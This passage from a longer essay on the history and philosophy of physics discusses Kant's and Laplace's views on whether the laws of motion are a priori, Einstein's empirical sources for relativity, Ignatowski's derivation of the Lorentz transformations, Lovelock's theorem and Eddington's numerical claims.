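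Suppose the inverse-square force is multiplied by 1 + kGM/(c²r), where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and k is an unknown number. With k = 1, Mercury's perihelion would advance by about 7 arcseconds a century. This is the right order of magnitude, and astronomers could have used it to work out which planet to watch and how accurately. The simplest choice is k = 1, but the observed advance requires k = 6. With k set to 6 to fit Mercury, the same formula gives about 8.6 arcseconds a century for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth, close to the values astronomers later measured.

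## Conditions of experience or facts of nature: Kant and Laplace, 1786–1799

The astronomers who calculated the planets' motions rarely asked why the laws of motion hold. In 1786 Immanuel Kant, a philosopher in Königsberg, argued that some laws of mechanics are a priori because nobody could experience an objective world without them. In 1799 Laplace, who had explained the drift of Jupiter and Saturn, gave the opposite answer, writing that the laws of motion are results of observation. He also worked out what mechanics would be like if one of them were different.

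### Kant's third option

D'Alembert and Euler had tried to show that the laws of motion could not have been otherwise. Kant thought that analysing concepts could never yield a law of nature, but he did not conclude that all such laws come from observation. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he argued for a third kind of knowledge, which he called synthetic a priori. For example, any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the remaining side. Nobody needs to measure triangles to know this, but Kant held that the concept of a triangle doesn't contain it. On his view, one has to construct a triangle in the imagination to see that it is true.

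Kant made a similar claim about causes. Someone looking over a house can see the roof before the cellar or the cellar before the roof, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Both have a series of perceptions, but only the second is watching something happen. He argued that we can draw this distinction only by assuming that events have causes, so that a rule fixes their order. An uncaused event is not a contradiction, but a person who did not assume causes could not tell changes in the world from changes in what they were looking at.

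Kant, in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), applied this idea to physics. He took the general concept of matter from experience and asked what reason could add without further observation. He held that a natural science needs necessary laws and mathematics, and he refused to call chemistry a science because its laws were "merely empirical". Guyer (2004), in *The principles of judgment and the foundations of science*, describes the book as exploring the framework that the results of physics must fit. Kant was therefore not claiming that a mind with no experience could arrive at mechanics.

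### Kant's laws of mechanics

Kant's first law of mechanics is that the total quantity of matter never changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Science*, he based it on a principle from the *Critique*, that no substance comes into being or perishes. Kant reasoned that matter consists of parts outside one another, so a body can lose matter only by losing parts, which still exist somewhere else. Consciousness, by contrast, might fade by degrees. The argument assumes that the parts of matter cannot fade in the same way. Physicists later found that the law is only approximately true of mass. A helium atom has about 0.7 percent less mass than the four hydrogen atoms that fuse to form it in stars.

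Kant's second law is that every change in matter has an external cause. He argued that every change has a cause, and that matter has no thoughts or desires that could move it from within, so the cause must lie outside. He added a version of Newton's law of inertia in brackets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two laws differ and that getting from one to the other would take further argument. The difficulty is that a body left alone keeps moving if "change" means a change in velocity, but stays where it is if "change" means a change in place, as under the older law F = kv.

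Kant could fill this gap with an argument from the book's opening chapter, that a body moving through a space at rest is equivalent to a body at rest in a space that moves the opposite way at the same speed. Uniform motion then needs no more of a cause than rest does. But this equivalence is close to Huygens's principle of relativity, which the law F = kv violates without contradicting itself. Kant's proof of inertia therefore works only if the relativity of motion is a condition of experience.

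Kant's third law is that action and reaction are equal. Christian Wolff had already offered an a priori proof of this. As Stan explains, Wolff divided the bodies in any interaction into an agent and a patient, and argued that there is no sufficient reason for the agent to exert more force than it takes to overcome the patient's resistance. Kant rejected the division because either body can count as the one that moves. If one body approaches another, the other approaches it by the same amount.

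Suppose a body of mass 1 moves at speed 3 toward a body of mass 2 at rest. Kant divides the closing speed of 3 between them in inverse proportion to their masses, giving 2 to the light body and 1 to the heavy one. Each then has a quantity of motion of 2, in opposite directions. These cancel in the collision, so the bodies come to rest relative to each other. An observer who saw the heavy body at rest before the collision sees both move together at speed 1 afterward.

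This result is correct for bodies that do not rebound, but the symmetry of their approach does not establish it. The distance between the bodies would shrink just as symmetrically if each had half the closing speed. Cotes's two globes also approach each other symmetrically, although an invisible hand is pushing one of them and neither acts on the other. To exclude that case, Kant relied on another principle from the *Critique*, that all external action is interaction.

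Kant divided the speed between the bodies according to their masses because of how he measured matter. He thought he could not count a body's parts, because matter is infinitely divisible, or use its volume, because materials differ in density. That left the body's quantity of motion at a given speed as the only general measure. This makes the division partly a matter of definition, but the definition works only if different collisions give consistent masses. Suppose that when A and B collide, A's velocity changes half as much as B's, and that when B and C collide, B's changes a third as much as C's. If each body has one fixed mass, A's velocity must change a sixth as much as C's when A and C collide. Mach later pointed out that only experience can show that masses measured in this way agree.

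Kant's three laws do not include Newton's second law. None of them gives the acceleration that a particular force produces in a particular body, so nobody could use them to calculate an orbit. Historians disagree about how far Kant's book builds on Newton. *The Metaphysical Foundations of Newtonian Science* interprets it as a foundation for the *Principia*, because Kant refers to Newton so often and discusses universal gravitation. Eric Watkins and Stan trace Kant's laws to Leibniz and Wolff instead. The absence of the second law favours their view, although Kant's interest in gravitation is certainly Newtonian.

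### Attraction spread over spheres

Kant argued that matter must have two basic forces, repulsion and attraction. If its parts only repelled one another, they would scatter to infinity, and if they only attracted one another, they would collapse into a point. He concluded that attraction is essential to matter and acts directly across empty space without limit.

He also suggested why attraction should weaken with the square of the distance. If a body's attraction spreads evenly in all directions, then at a distance r it is spread over a sphere of area 4πr². If the total stays the same, each unit of area receives a share proportional to 1/r².

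This derivation takes two lines of geometry, while Newton needed astronomers' records and a long chain of proofs. But other assumptions are just as free of contradiction and lead to different laws.

| Kant's assumption | An alternative | How attraction would then vary |
|---|---|---|
| Space has three dimensions | Space has four | As 1/r³ |
| Space is Euclidean | Space is hyperbolic, so spheres grow faster than r² | At a distance equal to the space's radius of curvature, 72 percent of the inverse-square value |
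| Nothing is lost on the way | A fixed fraction disappears in each unit of distance, as with lamplight in fog | Faster than 1/r² |
| Attraction spreads evenly | It stays in a narrow tube between the two bodies | The same at every distance |

The last row has a real example. Physicists think the force between two quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, stays roughly constant as they move apart, because its influence is confined to such a tube.

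The spreading argument would have counted against both Clairaut's extra term and Hall's exponent of 2.00000016, since neither fits a constant total force spread over ordinary spheres. Both proposals did fail. But someone who trusted the argument completely would also have insisted that the inverse-square law was exact, and Mercury's orbit showed that it was not.

As a young man Kant had reasoned in the opposite direction. In his first book, *Thoughts on the True Estimation of Living Forces*, he suggested that space has three dimensions because substances act on one another by an inverse-square law, and that a different law would have given space a different number of dimensions. Together the two arguments connect the force law with the number of dimensions, but we have to know one of these independently to deduce the other.

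### Gravitation and true motion

Scholars disagree about how much of gravitation Kant considered a priori. At the end of his chapter on forces, he wrote that universal attraction and its laws must be inferred from the data of experience. But Michael Friedman, an American philosopher of science, argues that Kant also needed gravitation to be more than a generalisation from observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning.

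Astronomers observe only relative motions, and these alone do not show whether the Sun or the Earth is really moving. On Friedman's interpretation, Kant's laws define what true motion is. A body's true motion is its motion relative to a frame of reference in which the laws hold, and the best available frame is centred on the solar system's centre of mass. To find that centre, astronomers need the masses of the Sun and planets. They can calculate these from the accelerations of planets and moons, provided that all bodies attract one another.

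Astronomers can work out from the orbits of Jupiter's moons, for instance, that the planet has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. The centre of mass of the Sun and Jupiter therefore lies about 740,000 kilometres from the Sun's centre, just outside its surface, and both bodies circle that point. Someone who doubted that Jupiter attracts the Sun could not make this calculation. Friedman concludes that Kant thought astronomers need universal attraction to establish the true motions, rather than discovering it afterwards.

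This is a good description of how astronomers use the theory, but it doesn't rule out their using another. A different law of attraction would also yield masses and a centre of mass, though not the same ones. Astronomers would then have to check which law gave consistent results.

### Laplace's mechanics for any law of force

Laplace addressed the question in the first book of *Mécanique céleste* (1799), translated into English in 1814 as *Laplace's Mechanics*. He treated inertia in two parts. He gave the same reason as d'Alembert for why a moving body follows a straight path. But he found it "not so evident" that the body should keep its speed, and he thought this impossible to discover a priori, since nobody knows the nature of the force that moves it. His evidence that it does was that bodies on Earth keep moving longer when they meet fewer obstacles, and that the planets have not perceptibly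 slowed for many ages.

His other law is that force is proportional to velocity. Laplace used "force" to mean the push that brings a body from rest up to its velocity, which corresponds to what is now called momentum. His law amounts to Newton's second law, and he wrote that we cannot know it a priori. We have learned from experience that two equal pushes in the same direction give a body twice the velocity that one of them gives.

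In chapter VI he dropped the law and let a body of mass m and speed v have a momentum of mφ(v), where φ is any function at all. In modern notation, with u for an arrow of length 1 that points along the motion, the equation of motion becomes

d/dt [mφ(v)u] = F.

Newton's mechanics is the case φ(v) = v. If instead φ(v) = v², a constant force must act on a resting body four times as long to give it twice the speed. This is strange but not contradictory, because every push on a resting body still produces one definite velocity as long as φ rises steadily from zero.

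Laplace also showed that most general principles of mechanics have counterparts for every φ. The total momentum of bodies that act only on one another stays constant. So does their angular momentum, with mφ(v) in place of mv. Energy is also conserved for the usual kinds of force, if one redefines the energy of motion. The last column of the table uses a body's momentum in Einstein's theory of relativity, where c is the speed of light.

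| | Any φ | φ(v) = v | φ(v) = v/√(1 − v²/c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | mφ(v) | mv | mv/√(1 − v²/c²) |
| Energy of motion | m∫vφ′(v)dv | ½mv² | mc²[1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1] |
| Does the centre of gravity of an isolated system always move uniformly? | Not in general | Yes | No |

More than a century before Einstein, Laplace had a general formula for the energy of motion that includes Einstein's as a special case, although he had no reason to single out that case. Like Laplace, Oikonomou (2026) leaves the relation between momentum and velocity open in *Particle Mechanics from Local Energy Conservation*. He starts from the requirement that a particle's energy stay constant at every instant and derives a general law of force without assuming a formula for kinetic energy.

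Under φ(v) = v², a collision can speed up the centre of gravity of two bodies without any outside force. If a body of mass 1 and speed 1 strikes an equal body at rest and sticks to it, the total momentum is 1, so the joined bodies move at a speed v for which 2v² = 1, or about 0.71. Their centre of gravity was moving at 0.5 before the collision.

An observer on Huygens's boat, moving at half the first body's speed, would see the bodies approach at equal speeds from opposite sides. By symmetry, they should stop when they meet. An observer on the bank should then see them move on at 0.5, not 0.71, so the rule φ(v) = v² cannot hold for both observers. If it governed the world, one state of rest would be the true one, and the rule would apply only to velocities measured relative to it.

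### The rolling globe and the pendulum

This gave Laplace a way to test φ. The Earth carries everything on its surface around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. If φ(v) is not proportional to v, the effect of a push should depend on its direction relative to the Earth's motion. Under φ(v) = v², for example, a light push in the direction of the Earth's motion would give a ball half the velocity that the same push at right angles would. A push at 45 degrees to the Earth's motion would send the ball off at about 63 degrees to it.

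Laplace described a globe resting on a very smooth horizontal plane and struck by the flat end of a cylinder moving along its own axis. He reported that the most exact experiments had shown no deviation from the direction of the blow. A pendulum would be a more sensitive test, because its period would depend on the plane in which it swings. Under φ(v) = v², the period would be about 41 percent longer along the Earth's motion than across it, but observers had found no such difference.

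These results show only that φ(v)/v does not noticeably change with speed near the Earth's speed. For a more complicated function φ, the ratio might happen to be constant only near that speed. Laplace thought this very improbable, and he added that the Earth moves about a thirtieth faster in winter than in summer. The solar system probably moves too, which would make the Earth's true speed vary even more over the year. Since observers had found no seasonal differences, he concluded that φ(v) = v.

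Laplace's argument relied on simplicity as well as measurement. He called inertia and the proportionality of force to velocity the most natural and simple laws imaginable, and he had no doubt that they come from the nature of matter. But because that nature is unknown, he wrote, they are for us "solely the consequences of observation". He claimed that mechanics needs only these two laws from experience, but his derivations also use the rule for adding forces and the equality of action and reaction.

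Others still hoped for a proof. The 1814 translation has a footnote on a Mr. Knight, who drew two forces at right angles and marked off along each the velocity it would produce alone. He argued that the diagonals of the two rectangles must coincide, since otherwise the combined force would move the body in a direction other than the force's own, and that velocity must therefore be proportional to force. Under φ(v) = v², pushes of 1 and 4 on a unit mass would separately give velocities of 1 and 2, so Knight's diagonals would differ. But the combined push of about 4.12 would give the body a velocity of about 2.03 in the direction of that push. There is no contradiction, because the rule doesn't allow the separate velocities to be added. The translator noticed that Knight needed independent proofs for the composition of forces and the composition of velocities.

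### Five parts in a billion

Laplace wrote that the proportionality of force to velocity prevents us from detecting a motion we share with everything around us. *Deducing Newton's second law from relativity principles* traces this connection through writers from Huygens to Einstein.

Laplace's conclusion was nevertheless slightly wrong. According to the theory of relativity, φ(v) is v/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 29.8 kilometres a second, or 0.0000993 of the speed of light, φ(v) exceeds v by about 4.9 parts in a billion. At half the speed of light the excess is 15 percent, and at 99 percent of the speed of light φ(v) is about seven times v.

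No experiment of Laplace's time could have revealed this. If one puts the relativistic φ into his mechanics and leaves the rest unchanged, a pendulum swinging along the Earth's motion differs from one swinging across it by about 0.0004 seconds a day. A clock accurate to a tenth of a second a day could not have detected a difference 200 times as large. In Einstein's theory even this difference disappears, because lengths and times also depend on motion.

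### What a consistent rival refutes

A law is logically necessary if and only if denying it leads to a contradiction, so a single consistent theory in which the law fails shows that it is not necessary. Laplace had infinitely many such theories, since he could relate force to velocity in any number of ways "which do not imply a contradiction". No analysis of the concepts of force, mass and velocity could therefore have proved Newton's second law. The relativistic φ is an even stronger example, because it is consistent and turned out to be closer to the truth than Newton's law.

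A law may be necessary in some sense even if a rival law is logically consistent. On Kripke's view, water is necessarily H₂O, although chemists could consistently suppose otherwise. Laplace's remark that the laws derive from the unknown nature of matter is compatible with a similar view of mechanics. But this kind of necessity would not help anyone establish the laws without observation.

Kant had claimed something weaker than logical necessity, so Laplace's rival laws don't directly refute him. Kant had written that a self-consistent concept of a body does not show that such a body could exist. To refute him, a rival law would have to hold in a world that is not only free of contradiction but also one that someone could experience as objective.

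Laplace's alternatives are consistent with Kant's three laws of mechanics. In all of them the quantity of matter is constant, a body left alone keeps its velocity, and bodies act equally on each other. Laplace varied the law that Kant had left out. His alternatives do conflict with Kant's claim about the relativity of motion, on which Kant's arguments for inertia and equal reaction depend.

On that point the rival laws do count against Kant. People living under φ(v) = v² would have lasting bodies, regular causes and reliable clocks, and they could tell a drifting ship from a house as well as we can. They could even detect their own true motion by rolling a ball in different directions, whereas Kant thought true motion had to be worked out through the laws of mechanics. The relativity of uniform motion is therefore not a condition of experience. A follower of Kant can reply that these people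 would still need causes and lasting bodies. That may be right, but both are compatible with every φ, so they give no reason to choose one φ over another.

### Friedman's revisable a priori

Relativity theory was a more serious problem for Kant, because it replaced Euclidean geometry and the ordinary addition of velocities, both of which he had considered a priori. In 1920 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach responded by separating two meanings of Kant's term. An a priori principle was supposed to be certain for all time and to make the objects of a science definable. Reichenbach gave up the first meaning and kept the second.

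Friedman developed this idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). On his account, the law of gravitation is an ordinary empirical law, which astronomers can test. But it is a law about accelerations, and nobody can say what a planet's acceleration is without geometry and a frame of reference, which the laws of motion supply. Friedman calls geometry and the laws of motion constitutively a priori, because without them the law of gravitation would have no definite consequences to test. Physicists replace such principles in a scientific revolution, and Friedman argues that they can do this rationally, partly because the new framework contains the old one as an approximation.

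The main objection comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that experience tests our beliefs only as a whole and that any of them may be revised. If the laws of motion can be revised too, it is hard to see what sets them apart. Friedman answers that they still play a different part, because the law of gravitation presupposes them and they make sense without it.

Laplace's experiment partly supports both sides. He treated Newton's second law as one of a family of possible laws and used pendulums to decide among them, so this law at least was open to an ordinary test. But he also assumed that velocities add as vectors and that time is the same for all observers. With these assumptions, the absence of any deviation led him to φ(v) = v. After Einstein changed them, the same result was consistent with φ(v) = v/√(1 − v²/c²). As Friedman says, the observation had consequences for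 φ only within a framework. However, Laplace did not know without observation that his framework was true, and physicists abandoned it largely because of experiments with light and electricity. If a priori means knowable without relying on observation, Friedman's principles are not a priori, even though the tests of their time depended on them.

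## Relativity and the reach of symmetry arguments, 1905–1971

Albert Einstein began both of his theories of relativity from other people's measurements, although people who believe that thought alone can produce physics usually offer him as their example. He was a patent clerk in Bern without a laboratory when, in 1905, he overturned assumptions about time and length that Newton, Kant and Laplace had shared. His best-known arguments are thought experiments with trains, rods and clocks.

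| Period | What Einstein relied on | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | The current in a coil depends only on how the coil and a magnet move relative to each other | Experiments since 1831 |
| 1905 | Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, in which light has a definite speed c | A century of experiments with charges, currents and magnets |
| 1905 | Stars shift by about 20 arcseconds to either side over the year | James Bradley's telescope, 1720s |
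| 1905 | Flowing water carries light along at less than half the water's own speed | Hippolyte Fizeau's experiment, 1851 |
| 1905 | Optical experiments do not reveal the Earth's motion | Repeated trials in the nineteenth century |
| 1907–1915 | All materials fall equally fast | Newton's pendulums and later, finer tests |
| 1907–1915 | Newton's law of gravitation is very accurate where gravity is weak | Astronomers' records |
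| 1907–1915 | Energy and momentum are conserved | Mechanics, and experiments on heat and electricity |
| 1907–1915 | Mercury's perihelion advances 43 arcseconds a century too fast | Le Verrier and Newcomb |

### Light, magnets and moving water

When a magnet and a coil of wire move relative to each other, a current flows in the coil. Before 1905, physicists explained this one way if the magnet was moving and another way if the coil was. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, pointed out that the current is the same in both cases. He also noted that attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, had failed. From these two facts, he conjectured that no experiment can reveal absolute rest.

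Einstein made this principle of relativity his first postulate. His second was that light travels through empty space at a fixed speed, c, whatever the motion of its source. From the two he derived the Lorentz transformations, which convert one observer's distances and times into those of another in uniform relative motion. Even his definition of simultaneity was partly empirical. He defined two distant clocks as agreeing if light takes the same time to go from one to the other as to come back, and assumed "in agreement with experience" that the speed over the round trip is always c.

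The principle of relativity alone would not have led Einstein to special relativity. For a time he considered that light might leave its source at speed c relative to the source, as a bullet leaves a gun. The principle would then hold for light without changing Newton's idea of time. Weinstein (2025) argues in *From Drag to Invariance* that Fizeau's experiment with flowing water ruled out this account of light.

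Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is about 1.33. If the water flows at speed u and carries the light along completely, the light should travel at c/n + u. Fizeau found that the water adds only about 0.44u, the fraction 1 − 1/n² that Augustin Fresnel had predicted from a theory of the ether. In Einstein's theory velocities no longer simply add, and the light's speed comes out as

(c/n + u)/(1 + u/(cn)) ≈ c/n + u(1 − 1/n²).

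Fresnel's fraction therefore follows from the new rule for adding velocities, without an ether.

Other experiments were less decisive than they seem in hindsight. In 1810 François Arago tested whether the amount a prism bends starlight changes over the year, and found no change. He had expected a change of about six arcseconds, which Weinstein judges too small for Arago's instruments to detect.

Scholars disagree more about how far Einstein's path to special relativity depended on the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in two perpendicular directions. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) presents special relativity as Einstein's solution to the puzzle the experiment raised. *Einstein's Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics prior to 1905* (Norton, 2004) holds that the experiment "played no memorable role" and that Fizeau's experiment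 and Bradley's observations of shifts in the stars' apparent positions counted for more. Einstein's recollections do not settle the matter because, according to *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (van Dongen, 2020), he gave the experiment a prominent place in early accounts and later denied that it had any direct role.

Whichever experiments mattered most, Einstein needed the electrical theory that earlier experiments had produced. Norton argues in *history of special relativity* that before Maxwell's electrodynamics, reflection on clocks and simultaneity could not properly have led to special relativity.

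### Falling bodies and the search for field equations

In 1907 Einstein began to extend relativity to gravity. Suppose a rocket pulls a closed room through empty space with steady acceleration. To a person inside, every dropped object seems to fall to the floor at the same rate. If gravity also makes all objects fall at the same rate, the person can't tell whether the room is accelerating or standing on a planet. Einstein made this equivalence a principle of his theory.

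The argument fails if lead and cork fall differently, since the person could then drop one of each to find out. Galileo's argument about tied stones had not ruled that out. Physicists ruled it out by comparing a body's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, with its inertial mass, which determines how strongly it resists acceleration. Zahavy gives the accuracy of these tests as one part in a thousand for Newton, one in ten million for Laplace and one in a billion for the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös.

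Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by generalising from data, because Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet. He is right that no failed prediction forced anyone to replace Newton's theory. But Einstein relied heavily on observations that agreed with Newton, above all the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which was an unexplained coincidence in Newton's theory.

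Einstein still had to find the field equations, which state how matter curves spacetime. *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) describes how Einstein used both physical and mathematical requirements to search for them. The physical requirements were that the equations conserve energy and momentum and reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mathematical requirement was general covariance, meaning that the equations keep the same form in every coordinate system. In a notebook from 1912–13, Einstein wrote down equations that met one set of requirements and then checked them against the other.

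He came close to the right equations at that time, with the help of the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. But he wrongly assumed that space must be exactly flat where gravity is weak, and so concluded that the covariant equations could not give Newton's law. In 1913 he published equations that met the physical requirements but were not generally covariant. In September 1915 he discovered that they failed even in uniformly rotating coordinates, so he returned to the mathematics he had abandoned and reached the final equations within two months. The theory he was completing gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number.

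### The Oxford lecture of 1933

Early in this search Einstein had little respect for mathematical beauty as a guide. In January 1912 Max Abraham published a theory of gravity that simply extended Newton's equations from three dimensions to four. Einstein later admitted that its beauty had fooled him for two weeks, until he saw that the theory conflicted with the Lorentz transformations. He wrote to a friend that this is what happens "when one operates formally, without thinking physically". In a 1918 letter that van Dongen quotes, he still held that a trustworthy theory must rest on "generalizable facts".

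By 1933 Einstein had changed his mind. In a lecture at Oxford, published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934), he said that "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". He claimed that one could arrive at general relativity and Maxwell's equations for empty space by looking for the simplest laws that certain kinds of field can obey.

In the same lecture, Einstein said that "pure logical thinking cannot yield us any knowledge of the empirical world". The two remarks are compatible if the first is about inventing laws and the second about establishing them. Einstein thought that mathematics suggests the right equations but that only experience can test whether they describe anything. His confidence in simplicity also rested on experience. He wrote that "our experience hitherto" justifies the belief that nature is mathematically simple, and Norton argues that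 he chiefly meant his own experience in November 1915. He had ignored the mathematics for three years and, as a result, had nearly lost credit for the equations to the mathematician David Hilbert.

Einstein's experience probably did not support so strong a conclusion. As van Dongen says, he had needed both physics and mathematics in 1915. In the lecture, Einstein cited a third success, a kind of field called semivectors, which he had developed with Walter Mayer. The simplest equations for these fields seemed to explain why there are two kinds of charged particle, one heavy and one light. The result proved spurious, and he soon dropped it. He spent the rest of his life using the same method to look for a unified theory of gravity and electricity, but never found one that worked.

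Einstein had rejected an elegant theory of this kind in 1918, telling Hermann Weyl that his work was a great intellectual achievement "except for the agreement with reality". Weyl had extended the geometry of general relativity to include electromagnetism, but in his theory the rate of a clock depended on where it had been. Atoms act as clocks because each element emits light of fixed frequencies. Atoms of the same element with different histories would therefore emit different frequencies, and the sharp spectral lines that astronomers and chemists observe would not exist.

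Norton adds two reasons to distrust the record of simple theories. Mathematicians often build or improve a notation to suit a theory that already works, as they did for quantum mechanics after 1925, and this makes its equations look simple. There may also be true laws that no available notation makes simple, and physicists would be less likely to have found those.

### Ignatowski's derivation

In *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity* (1910), Vladimir Ignatowski asked whether the Lorentz transformations are the only ones that satisfy the principle, without assuming anything about light. A modern version of his argument needs only school algebra.

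Suppose one observer stands on a riverbank and another on a boat moving along it at speed v. Both set their clocks to zero as they pass each other. The observer on the bank records an event at position x and time t, and the observer on the boat records the same event at x′ and t′.

1. Space and time are uniform, so a metre or a second counts the same everywhere and always. This means that x′ and t′ are each a fixed multiple of x plus a fixed multiple of t. The boat is always at x′ = 0 and at x = vt, so x′ = γ(x − vt), where γ is a number that may depend on v.
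2. Space has no preferred direction, so the observer on the boat sees the bank recede at the same speed v. For the bank, x = 0 and x′ = −γvt. This equals −vt′ only if t′ = γt at x = 0. In general, then, t′ = γ(t − fx), where f may also depend on v.
3. By the principle of relativity, the same formulas convert the boat's records back into the bank's if one reverses v. Reversing v cannot change γ, since that would single out a direction. So x = γ(x′ + vt′). Substituting for x′ and t′ gives x = γ²(1 − fv)x, and therefore γ = 1/√(1 − fv).
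4. Now let a second boat move at speed u relative to the first. Converting from the bank to the first boat and then to the second must give formulas of the same form as converting directly. In that form, the multiplier of x in the position formula equals the multiplier of t in the time formula. After the two conversions these multipliers are γ(u)γ(v)[1 + u f(v)] and γ(u)γ(v)[1 + v f(u)]. They are equal only if f(v)/v = f(u)/u. Since u and v can be any two speeds, f/v is the same number for all of them. Call it K.

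Putting f = Kv into the formulas gives

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − Kv²),  t′ = (t − Kvx)/√(1 − Kv²).

If K = 0, these reduce to x′ = x − vt and t′ = t, which is Newton's case, where time is the same for all observers. If K = 1/c², they are Einstein's Lorentz transformations. The derivation also gives the rule for combining speeds. If the second boat moves at u relative to the first, it moves at (u + v)/(1 + Kuv) relative to the bank. For any positive K, something that moves at 1/√K for one observer moves at that speed for all observers.

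A negative K has strange consequences. Let K = −1/a², where a is a speed. If the first boat moves to the right at 2a relative to the bank, and the second moves to the right at 2a relative to the first, the rule gives the second boat a velocity of 4a/(1 − 4) = −4a/3 relative to the bank, so it moves to the left. The two conversions together also turn t into −0.6t for events at x = 0. If a person there on the bank lit a match and blew it out ten seconds later, then for an observer on the second boat, the person would blow it out six seconds before lighting it.

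No formula with a positive square root describes that second boat, so a negative K breaks the requirement in step 4 that combined conversions keep the same form. Assuming that all observers agree on the order of events in a single object's life also excludes a negative K. With a positive K, observers can disagree about order only for events too far apart for anything slower than 1/√K to travel between them.

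Reasoning therefore restricts the constant K to zero or a positive number. *Relativity without light* (Anker and Ziegler, 2020) gives a short modern proof and describes Einstein's case as "one of only few possibilities". Laplace had allowed momentum to depend on velocity through any function φ(v), but Ignatowski's premises leave only v/√(1 − Kv²) if momentum is to be conserved for every observer.

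*A Discussion of Special Relativity* (2012) recounts that Ignatowski had to turn to electrodynamics to bring in the speed of light, although he thought he had made Einstein's postulate about light superfluous. Newton's case (K = 0) and Einstein's (K > 0) both satisfy every step of the derivation, so further analysis of the premises can't decide between them. The size of a positive K depends on the units, and measuring distance in light-seconds can set it to 1. Reasoning leaves open whether K is zero and, if it isn't, how the speeds of boats, planets and light compare with 1/√K.

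There are several ways to find out whether K is zero. *Can Lorentz transformations be determined by the null Michelson-Morley result?* (2017) replaces the light postulate with that result. The lifetimes of fast particles provide a test that doesn't involve light. In the 1970s, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, stored muons, which are unstable particles related to the electron, at 99.94 percent of the speed of light. These muons lived about 29 times as long as muons at rest, whereas the lifetimes would have been the same if K were zero.

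The premises also depend on observation. Laplace's rival laws are self-consistent, even though they violate the principle of relativity. *Derivation of the Lorentz transformation without the use of Einstein's second postulate* (2017) assumes that space is continuous and notes that this holds down to about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a limit that can only come from experiment.

Still, Huygens could have followed this derivation in the 1650s, since he accepted the principle of relativity and knew the algebra. He could have discovered that t′ = t was an assumption with a family of alternatives. Nobody noticed this for two and a half centuries, and physicists found the alternative only after electrical theory had given them a speed that seemed to be the same for every observer.

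### Lovelock's theorem

In his autobiography of 1949 Einstein claimed that formal conditions determine the equations of gravitation "all but completely". The mathematician David Lovelock proved a precise version of this in 1971. His theorem concerns the metric, written g_μν, which is the set of numbers that gives the distances and times between neighbouring events. It asks what can stand on the left side of a field equation if the right side, T_μν, describes the energy and momentum of matter. Lovelock assumed the following:

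- The left side depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives.
- It is a symmetric tensor with two indices, so the equation has the same form in all coordinates.
- Its divergence is zero, which ensures that energy and momentum are conserved locally.
- Spacetime has four dimensions.

He showed that the field equations must then be

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν,

where R_μν and R measure the curvature of spacetime and κ and Λ are constants. These are Einstein's equations of 1915, with the cosmological term Λ that he added in 1917. Where gravity is weak and Λ is negligible, they give Newton's inverse-square law.

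The theorem does not fix the value of either constant. To agree with Newton's theory, κ must be 8πG/c⁴, and both G and c come from measurement. The theorem does not fix even the sign of κ, and with the opposite sign ordinary matter would repel instead of attract. The constant Λ adds an acceleration of Λc²r/3 away from a central mass. With the value astronomers now accept, about 10⁻⁵² per square metre, this is less than one part in 10²² of the Sun's pull on the Earth, too small for any study of the planets to have revealed. Einstein introduced Λ to keep the universe from collapsing and withdrew it in 1931, after astronomers had found that the universe expands. In 1998 astronomers found from distant exploding stars that the expansion is speeding up, and brought Λ back.

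Each premise also excludes theories that physicists have seriously considered.

| Premise | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|
| The metric alone describes gravity | A second field affects gravity too, as in Carl Brans and Robert Dicke's theory of 1961, where the strength of gravity can vary from place to place |
| There are no derivatives beyond the second | Terms with the square of the curvature, which can change gravity at short distances |
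| The divergence is zero | Equations under which matter can gain or lose energy and momentum locally, as Peter Rastall proposed in 1972 |
| Spacetime has four dimensions | Further terms that meet all the other premises, which Lovelock worked out himself |

Using a metric to describe gravity already relies on the observation that gravity, unlike electric forces, moves bodies of every material along the same path. Gravity could not otherwise be treated as the shape of spacetime.

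That observation also does not lead to Einstein's equations by itself. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström completed a simpler theory in which the metric can change only by an overall scale at each point. It is consistent, agrees with special relativity and makes all materials fall alike. But in his theory Mercury's perihelion would move backward by about 7 arcseconds a century instead of forward by 43, and the Sun would not bend starlight. Astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse and found that the Sun does bend their light.

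### Eddington's numbers

Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer who led one of the 1919 eclipse expeditions, later made a bolder claim than Einstein ever did. In *Relativity Theory of Protons and Electrons* (1936), he wrote that an intelligence that knew nothing of our universe, but knew the system of thought by which humans interpret their experience, could arrive at all the physics we have learned from experiment. He wrote that it could deduce the existence and properties of radium, but not particular facts such as the size of the Earth.

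Eddington's project was more ambitious than Lovelock's theorem, because he meant to deduce the constants as well. He concentrated on pure numbers, which don't depend on the choice of units. One of these is the fine-structure constant, α = e²/(2ε₀hc), which measures the strength of the electric force. Here e is the charge of a proton, h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and ε₀ is a constant that depends on the units of charge. Measurements in the late 1920s put 1/α near 137.

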